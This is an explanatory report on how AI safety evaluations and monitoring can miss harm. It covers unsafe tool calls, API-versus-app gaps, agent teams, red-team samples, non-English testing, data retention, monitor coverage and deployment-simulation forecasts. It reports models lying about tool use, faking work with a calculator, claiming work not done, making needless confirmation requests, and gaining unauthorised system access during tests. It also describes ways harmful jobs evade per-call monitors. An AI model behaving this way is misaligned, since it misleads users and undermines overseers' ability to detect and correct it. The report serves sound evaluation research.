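Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often. Mistral refused the smallest share in chat but was safer than Qwen with tools. Ranking these models by their chat refusals would have put them in the wrong order for use as agents.

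The table does not show that tools make every model more dangerous. Mistral failed to refuse 56.5% of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe tool calls on only 35.4%. The two figures measure different things, because a model can fail to refuse without doing anything forbidden. Command R has the lowest rate of unsafe calls mainly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

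The two versions also differed in wording. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts named specific ones, so some of the difference could come from the phrasing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) partly separates the effect of wording from the effect of tools. Qwen3-8B refused 97.1% of harmful requests in ordinary conversation and 99.0% when the prompt only framed the work as an agent's. Refusals fell when the model had tools available, and fell further when the prompt called for action. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Both models are small, but these results suggest that the drop comes from the tools and the push to use them, not from the agent framing.

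A test can also include the right runs and still give the wrong result. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six of the leading models they tested sometimes refused in their final message after making the forbidden tool call. There were 219 such runs even when the instructions stressed safety. A judge who read only the final message would have passed them all. This is measurement error because the runs were in the sample. Checking the tool calls would fix it, but would not help with a sample that contained only chats.

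### The API as a separate setting

Developers who use the API write their own *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. The model company's chat app uses the company's system prompt and may also have filters that an API customer's product may lack. Most automated tests use the API because it is cheaper and easier to script, so their results may not apply to either the chat app or the products that customers build.

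Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot app. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which measures how often a model takes the user's side whichever side of a dispute the user is on. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API, so an API test would have made the app look much less sycophantic than it was. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests hardly changed the gap. The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same version of each model.

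Other comparisons found differences in both directions. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more sycophancy in the app for three of four models. For DeepSeek, one measure of sycophancy was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app. The study also cites earlier evidence that the apps for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated sensitive requests more strictly than their APIs.

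In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 long conversations with ChatGPT in which a simulated user expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and the app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app than through the API. When the researchers repeated a test on the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so even a correct comparison between the API and the app may not stay correct.

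Typed tests also leave out voice. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four companies' models the story of a user who had been injured in a quarrel. They collected 30 replies from each model in the typed app, 30 in the voice app and 30 through the API. All 120 typed-app replies told the user to get medical care, but only 81 of the 120 voice-app replies did. All 120 API replies also gave that advice, but none asked whether the user was safe, while 55 of the typed-app replies did. The API tests used different model versions from the apps, which may explain part of that difference. The study used only one story, so it can show that the setting matters but not how much it matters in general.

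The API also serves thousands of products with different instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira tested each model with a neutral system prompt, a prompt that stressed safety, and a prompt that encouraged tool use. Depending on the prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 points in the most sensitive one. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, safety instructions reduced how often models made unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A developer that tests its model with one careful system prompt has therefore tested it only for customers who write similar prompts.

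### How do teams of agents differ from single agents?

A company may also split a job among several agents, which tests of a single agent don't cover. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine agents (one project manager and eight programmers). All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else at $500, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order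 to save money.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's, and the gap varied by model. It was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another job, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither testing the single agent nor testing the team on one job would have predicted the team's results on the other.

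The transcripts suggest a reason for the gap. Programmers responsible for one part often did not test the whole program, and those who noticed that it was missing patients were less likely to fix a problem outside their own part. Across the five models, the average gap on the sepsis job was 24 points. It shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker for the news recommender. Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably helped. The best remedy was putting one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

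Srinivasan and colleagues chose the two programming jobs because earlier work had already found a gap on them. Their results therefore show that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but not how often this happens. On ten consulting tasks, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller or absent for most of the newer models. Testing every possible team is also impractical, because choosing one of five models for each of nine distinct roles gives almost two million teams, even before varying the instructions or who may talk to whom.

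### What can a red team's results prove?

Survey researchers call a sample *purposive* when someone chooses its units deliberately instead of drawing them at random. A red-team pool is a purposive sample because the company recruits people for their skills, and those people try whatever they think is most likely to work.

Red-team attempts can prove that a failure exists but cannot give its rate in ordinary use. If ten testers make 1,000 attempts and 40 succeed, the 4% is not the chance that an ordinary user will get a harmful answer, because most users never try to. It is also not an attacker's chance of success, since attackers may be more persistent than the testers or know different tricks. Even if all 1,000 attempts failed, the rule of three would not apply, because the attempts were not a random sample of later use. Estimating the number of undiscovered failures requires other methods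 and further assumptions.

Readers of a red-team report need to know who took part, what they knew and how long they searched. Ten people will try fewer things in an afternoon than in a month.

Some of the best-documented pools come from governments. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) identifies three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. It found no later published exercise, and all three came before most of the recent growth in agent use. The United States did not take part in the third.

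*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise, in which the institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, and sent them to two open-weight models. Each institute checked the replies in one to three languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreak attempts. Vij, Chua and colleagues caution that most languages had few reviewers and that the results come from a single run.

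The agent exercise that Seah and colleagues describe used two models, nine languages and 158 tasks. Of these tasks, 148 came from existing public data sets, and Kenya's institute wrote the other ten. Some of the existing tasks began as chat tests, and the institutes changed requests for instructions into requests for action. The exercise covered many languages but mostly reused existing ideas about what might go wrong. A kind of fraud that is common in Kenya but unknown to the people who write English benchmarks could have entered only through the ten new tasks. The tools were simulated, which prevented accidents but may have made it easier for a model to recognise a test. The institutes say they aimed more to improve testing methods than to measure how safe the models were.

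A pool can also be narrow because of its members' expertise. For *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 12 clinicians in the United States to write scenarios for testing how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. Seven came from more than 100 applicants to a public advertisement, after interviews and a paid trial, and five from earlier research collaborations. They had 2 to 26 years of experience (median 9) in schools, hospitals, community services and private practice. Clinicians like these are well placed to recognise a dangerous reply, but they mostly meet young people who have reached some kind of care, and a teenager who confides only in a chatbot may behave differently.

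### What happens outside English?

Translating a test keeps the task the same, which makes it easier to attribute a change in results to language. *MAPS* (2025) did this with four agent benchmarks in eleven languages and found that agents became less capable and less secure outside English. But a translated task still has the names, documents and assumptions of its original setting.

Ranaldi and colleagues instead built the tasks in WorldBench separately for each place. It covers seven languages in eight settings, with British and American English counted separately. People wrote the first 80 tasks for each setting, and software generated more from these examples. Forty reviewers per setting, all born and living in the relevant country, then checked whether the tasks and documents were realistic.

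Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 58.4% of the American tasks without altering other files, but only 38.6% of the Chinese ones. It averaged 57.6% in the two English settings and 46.4% in the other six. If a company's work were spread evenly across the eight settings, an English-only test would overstate the success rate by 8.4 percentage points. The gap varies by model. Qwen-3-4B, from a Chinese developer, scored 13.8% on both the American and Chinese tasks.

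The tasks differ between settings, so some of these gaps may be due to differences in difficulty. But language and local conventions also seem to matter. In a manual review of 400 failures, agents had used the wrong local format, such as an American date in an Italian document, in 21.4% of the non-English failures and 6.8% of the English ones.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, reproduce figures from an earlier study of errors in tool calls.

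| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

A common cause of failed tool calls is that the model understands the request and picks the right tool, but fills in the details in the user's language when the tool accepts only English. A flight search, for example, might fail because the city's name is in Chinese characters. All five models made the most errors in Chinese and, among the non-English languages, the fewest in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less written text online. A tester who checked only English and Igbo, expecting the least common language to be the hardest, would have missed the worst results.

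Many of these errors are harmless because the tool rejects the request and the agent can try again. They become a safety problem when a tool accepts a wrong value, such as a date with the day and month reversed. Safety evaluations in other languages therefore have to check what the agent did, as well as whether it refused harmful requests.

### Testing for teenagers and inexperienced users

Nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice, according to research that Mock and colleagues cite. Mock and colleagues used the clinicians' 106 scenarios to create 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and a language model playing a teenager. The researchers varied how much the teenager revealed, whether they accepted help, and how they reacted when the chatbot refused something, then scored the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria.

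The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied. When a system prompt gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence, failures fell to 24.9%. The overall figure doesn't show how uneven the improvement was. Failures that involved encouraging emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

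When the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 points among chatbots with no special instructions. More than 80% of these chatbots did worse. A test that ended at the first refusal would have missed these failures.

The clinicians wrote scenarios that called for a careful response, so these rates do not describe teenagers' conversations in general. All the conversations went through APIs, while teenagers mostly use apps, which may have their own protections. No teenagers took part. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments, but they could judge only whether it sounded like the young people they knew.

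Inexperienced adults can cause harm without trying to get around any rule. They may not know that an agent can send a message without asking first, or that a folder contains other people's data. Testing with security experts is a poor way to find such mistakes, because experts know what to avoid. The agent exercise's tasks with unclear recipients and overlooked passwords are more like these mistakes, although testers wrote them on purpose. Watching beginners use an agent with dummy files would probably reveal mistakes that no tester had thought of.

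### The case for looking only for severe failures

Many red-teamers would say their job is to find the worst things a model can do before someone else does, and that studying typical users doesn't help much with that. If a dangerous failure occurs once in a million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including it. A skilled tester might find it in a day, and the developer can then fix it without knowing how common it was.

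This is a good reason to use purposive samples to find failures. A developer who reports only that testers found a particular failure, and that a fix now blocks it, doesn't need to estimate how often users would have encountered it.

Experts finding nothing serious does not show that a model is safe, because they can find only what their access and knowledge allow. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, the largest fall in safety appeared only when nine agents shared the work, so a red team with access to a single agent could not have found it. A team with no Hindi speakers would likewise miss a severe failure that occurs only in Hindi.

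Minor failures can also add up. If an agent damages one file in 1% of 50 million runs, it damages 500,000 files, but a team looking for catastrophes would not be interested in any single case. Finding out whether the rate is 1% or 0.01% requires a sample of ordinary runs. A company could still give its experts most of the testing budget, but it should not expect them to measure that rate.

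## Which AI activity can safety monitoring see?

A company can sample ordinary runs only from activity it can read. When a person types into the company's own chat app, the message and reply pass through its systems and usually leave a record. Other ways of using the same model leave the company with less of a record. Some customers have agreements that limit what the company keeps, some reach the model through another firm's cloud, and some use an app built by a third party. With an open-weight model, the whole exchange can take place on a private machine.

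Some of these gaps prevent software from checking the activity as it happens, while others only prevent staff from reading it or researchers from studying it months later.

### Agreements that limit retention

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated checks. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all their content out of the logs, or Zero Data Retention, which also stops some API features from storing that content. In return, these customers take responsibility for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

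According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software still evaluates each interaction under Zero Data Retention, but staff cannot read the text and OpenAI does not keep it afterwards. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic offers similar terms to some business customers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores none of these customers' data after the model replies, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that label text as harmful or harmless. It can therefore count how many of a customer's requests a classifier flagged, but it cannot later run a better classifier on text it did not store.

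The terms also vary by model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping text from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero-retention agreements. It left the terms for other models unchanged, according to the policy text reproduced in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. If stored text later showed more misuse of Fable than of an older model, part of the difference could come from customers whose text Anthropic had not kept before. Smoking estimates rose for a similar reason when the US telephone survey added mobile phones.

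The customers missing from the logs differ systematically from the rest. OpenAI lets businesses choose where it stores their data, but they need approval for special retention controls before choosing a region outside the United States. Ordinary logs are therefore likely to contain too little text from companies that need local storage, such as some in Japan or India. Agents make different mistakes in different languages, so a failure rate calculated from those logs could be wrong for OpenAI's customers as a whole.

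### Clouds, third-party apps and private machines

Customers who use Mythos-class models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, must turn on retention, but the stored data stays in Amazon's cloud. Anthropic describes the same arrangement for Google's cloud. For Claude Platform on AWS, another way to use Claude through Amazon, Anthropic handles the stored data itself. When the data stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud, automated checks can still run there, but Anthropic's staff may need that company's co-operation to read or study the text.

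If an AI developer's software flags 50 worrying requests from a school's homework app, the developer may not know whether they came from one pupil or 50, because the developer sees the app as a single customer. The developer's records can also stop partway through an agent's task. Agents often use outside tools through *MCP servers*, which OpenAI describes as third-party services with their own retention policies. The developer's log may show that an agent called a payment tool but not what the tool did next.

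When a person downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the developer receives no data, so it cannot read or even count these uses. If the person rents computing power to run the model, the hosting company may have some records, but the developer still has none.

| Route to the model | Automated checks by the developer | Reading by the developer's staff | Later study of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
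| OpenAI API, default terms | Yes | Possible | Usually for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, Zero Data Retention | Yes, one interaction at a time | No, apart from suspected abuse images | No, with the same exception |
| Claude API, zero data retention | Yes, and Anthropic keeps the results | Only text kept for legal reasons or to combat misuse | Only that text and the results |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | No | No | No |

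Text that nobody keeps is also unavailable for usage studies and for simulations that replay real conversations.

### Recorded, examined and detected

A company that says "We monitor 95% of activity" could mean that it records 95% of activity, that its software or staff examine 95%, or that it detects 95% of harmful events. The first two, the *recorded share* and the *examined share*, are fractions of all activity, while the third, the *detected share*, is a fraction of harmful events.

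Suppose agents complete a million runs in a month, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The company records 95% of all runs but only 80% of the harmful ones, because people planning harm prefer routes that leave no record. Software examines a random fifth of the recorded runs. It flags half of the harmful runs it examines and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff have time to read 200 of the flagged runs, chosen at random.

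| Stage | All runs | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded | 950,000 | 800 |
| Examined by software | 190,000 | 160 |
| Flagged | about 1,980 | 80 |
| Read by staff | 200 | about 8 |

Although 95% of runs are recorded, the software detects only 8% of the harmful runs, and staff read fewer than 1% of them. The missing records are a coverage problem, examining only one recorded run in five is sampling, and the software's failure to flag some harmful runs it examines is measurement error. Recording every run would raise the share of harmful runs detected only to 10%, while a perfect detector would raise it to 16%. Examining every recorded run would raise it to 40% but produce nearly 9,900 flags. Staff who still read 200 flags at random would still find only about eight harmful runs. They would do better if the software ranked its flags by severity.

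Under Zero Data Retention, software can examine every interaction even though OpenAI keeps none of the text. Anthropic, by contrast, kept transcripts for 11 months without running its usual checks on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors produced 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where people give feedback on Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, along with the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

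Because the transcripts still existed, Anthropic could use Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from planned red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Estimating what Sonnet 5 missed would require checking a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If transcripts had been kept for only 30 days and exchanges had been spread evenly over time, only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges would have been left to check.

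*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of a conversation after every reply, names the kind of harm and gives a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

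The 78% measures Claude's agreement with a stronger classifier, not the share of all harmful conversations that Claude detects. Both can miss the same conversation, the stronger classifier can also flag a harmless one, and nobody has a complete list of harmful conversations to test them against. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is a reason to use several detectors.

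Human review can also miss problems. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Most requests may well deserve approval, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. But Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention after many requests. If so, an action can count as reviewed even though the person had no real chance of noticing a problem.

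Reading agents' work afterwards is also impractical. In *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, Fortin (2026) reports from the company's staff study that even non-technical employees would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

### When harm is spread over many calls

Most automated checks work on a defined unit, such as one call to the model or one conversation. OpenAI's checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. The company acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, for example when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or co-ordinates several accounts. An agent can also drift from its instructions during a task and continue after its user has told it to stop, and a check that covered only the later steps would miss the order to stop.

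Suppose someone splits a harmful job into 20 calls that each look ordinary, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary calls. The classifier has an 18% chance of flagging at least one of the 20. A harmless job of 20 calls has the same chance of being flagged, so a flag is no reason to suspect that a job is harmful. Checking every call individually does not solve this problem, because the evidence of harm is in how the calls fit together.

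Sampling makes it even harder to see a job that is split across several calls. If a company keeps a random 10% of calls, it has a one-in-100,000 chance of keeping all five calls of a five-call job. If it instead samples 10% of accounts and keeps all their calls, the chance is 10%, provided that all five calls came from one account. If each call came from a different account, the chance is again one in 100,000. To improve those odds, the company would need to link the accounts before sampling, for example through a shared payment card. It could not link calls to its own model with calls the same person made to a competitor's model.

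In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had to judge each API call in isolation. It concluded that effective oversight of agents will require new forms of monitoring after release.

### How well does Anthropic monitor its own agents?

A company's own agents should be the easiest to monitor, because no customer's privacy is at stake and the company controls the computers, but Anthropic has still found gaps. In an April 2026 risk document, it said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. Its August Risk Report included a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

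In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run in an outside company's environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use.

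In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included figures on how the company oversees agents on its own systems. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary, gives these figures for August:

| Measure | August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of agent actions that pass through a monitor | 100% |
| Share blocked | 0.002% |
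| Cases that people review | about 50 a week |

The 100% figure is the share of activity that was examined, and it is hard to compare with the statement two weeks earlier that monitoring covered "most" other forms of internal use. The two could be consistent if the 100% figure combines several kinds of monitor or covers a narrower set of systems. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform, so even if all 50 weekly reviews concerned that platform, there would be only one review a week for every 600 of those agents.

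The blocking rate of one in 50,000 also can't show how safe the agents are, because it would be low both if they rarely misbehaved and if the monitor missed most of their misbehaviour. Park says that to verify the system, outsiders would need its detection rate on known misbehaviour and independent red-teaming. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It proposes that evaluators working inside a company test whether monitors cover every internal use of its models, and separately test whether those monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue.

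Outside checks have been limited so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's August report. Reviewers who have only the report can check its argument for consistency but can't compare a coverage figure with the underlying records. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact the review, though it removed nothing. It now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

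Comparable figures from other developers are hard to find. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but this was the outlet's own judgement and predates Anthropic's September figures. OpenAI's August announcement explains how it monitors zero-retention customers but does not give the share of harmful activity it detects. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. monika_j and Hobbhahn also mention a first pilot of embedded evaluation with OpenAI.

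### The case for keeping no record

Developers have good reasons not to keep every transcript. Businesses send models medical records, financial data and unpublished research, and many have legal or contractual duties to control who holds them. Deleting transcripts also prevents anyone from later stealing them and curious employees from reading them. OpenAI argues that many organisations cannot let a provider retain sensitive content. A strict retention rule might lead some of them to run an open-weight model on their own machines, which would reduce the developer's coverage.

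One option is to check the text and then discard it. Automated checks can still run and flags can still be counted, but staff cannot confirm whether a flag was correct. They also cannot return to the text after learning of a new kind of misuse, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts.

OpenAI is trying to partly address this limitation with Private Safety Processing, which it began testing with early customers in August 2026 and now lists among its API controls. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the text. The customer can investigate and choose whether to share more.

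This works best when the customer is honest and one of its users or agents is causing harm. If the customer is the attacker, the attacker holds the evidence, and OpenAI must decide whether to act on the software's signal alone. For severe risks, OpenAI can give written notice, withdraw the usual zero-retention terms for a particular model and customer, and let staff read content that its classifiers flag.

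Keeping only flagged text protects most customers' privacy, but the company then can't measure what its classifiers miss, because that requires some unflagged text too. OpenAI's terms for one of its newer API features let it keep a sample of requests, as well as flagged content, for automated review under its private-processing option. If the sample is random, OpenAI could run a stronger classifier on it to estimate how often the first one fails, without any employee reading the text.

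Aggregate statistics, like those in Anthropic's Economic Index, are another option, but they are better for measuring how use is changing than for finding the few people who intend harm. They could show that agent use is growing faster than chat, but they could also hide a rare form of misuse by leaving out small groups to protect privacy.

### What do governments require?

Once the European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 72 will require providers to monitor these systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's lifetime. The data can come from organisations that use the system, which would help where the provider cannot see how a customer's product works. But the duty excludes sensitive operational data from law-enforcement users, so some use falls outside the required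 monitoring.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. A provider can report only the incidents it learns about, so it may report few because its model is safe or because its monitoring is weak. Neither article sets a minimum share of activity that a company must record or examine, or a minimum share of harmful events that it must detect.

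Developers commonly have one model review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. If a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, a company could still record and examine every action but detect less of the harm.

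## Can real conversations replayed through a new model predict its behaviour?

A company that keeps its users' conversations can use them to test a new model before release. It gives the model the beginning of an old conversation, has it write the next reply, and counts how often the replies go wrong. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*. A random sample of recent conversations, unlike a red team's prompts, has the same mix of requests as the usage it came from.

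OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced the method as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests. The sampling frame is a log of real use rather than invented prompts. But the log is already out of date when the new model comes out, and it never contained every kind of use.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone tiling a kitchen floor asks ChatGPT which tiles suit a damp room, and the current model recommends porcelain. They then say the floor measures 3.4 by 2.7 metres and the tiles cost €38 a square metre, and ask for the total cost. The model answers €348.84, and the conversation moves on to grout.

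Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps. First, they draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. If the sample includes the question about cost, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. Second, the new model writes its own answer, using tools like those it would have in ChatGPT.

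Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For example, the new model might type "9.18 × 38" into its web browser, get the right total, and behave as though it had looked something up. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking*, and it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Fourth, the researchers add any new kind of misbehaviour to their list, finalise the instructions for a *grader* (a model that labels replies), and use the share of replies that show each kind as the forecast. Fifth, after release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

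The method tests one reply at a time. If the new model had told the tiler to buy 10% extra for breakages, the tiler might have asked a different next question, and the replay would not show that question. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide measurement error. If a grader misses half of all lies in both sets of conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate of lying is twice the measured rate.

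Replaying old conversations can reveal a failure that appears in none of them, because they may already contain the requests that provoke it in the new model. Williams and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.1 retrospectively and concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. This was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so finding it is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

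### How accurate were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment and sexual content to claims of work the model had not done. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March. After the model's release, they improved the simulation and froze revised forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

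The simplest alternative is to forecast that nothing will change, so that GPT-5.4 misbehaves as often as GPT-5.2 did. These are the results for seven of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | "No change" forecast | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
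| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. For calculator hacking, it forecast a rate well below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast.

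Across all the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because rates differ hugely between categories. A forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content would also get a high correlation.

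Williams and colleagues had planned to test whether the simulation beat the "no change" forecast. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of incidents they later counted, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). Without the category for fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. In its later system card for GPT-5.6, a published safety report, OpenAI says that its grader for this category is known to be less precise, so measurement error may have contributed. Still, excluding the category after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of freezing the forecasts.

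The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed a lot. Its predictions were closer than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer does not know before release which categories will change that much.

The study's best-known result is that the simulation was better than *challenging prompts* at predicting whether a category's rate would rise or fall. Challenging prompts are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI already uses them in its safety reports. They exist for nine of the categories, so three new releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Over all 27, the simulation was correct in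 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they showed no change each time, while the rate in real use rose or fell. Without extremism, the simulation still scores higher, with 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts, but the sample is small and the same few categories recur in it.

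OpenAI could not fairly compare its later forecasts, for GPT-5.5, with what happened in ChatGPT because it had changed its simulation so much since making them.

### Where did the errors come from?

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed, which is a coverage problem, or because the test environment works differently from the real product, which is measurement error. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4.

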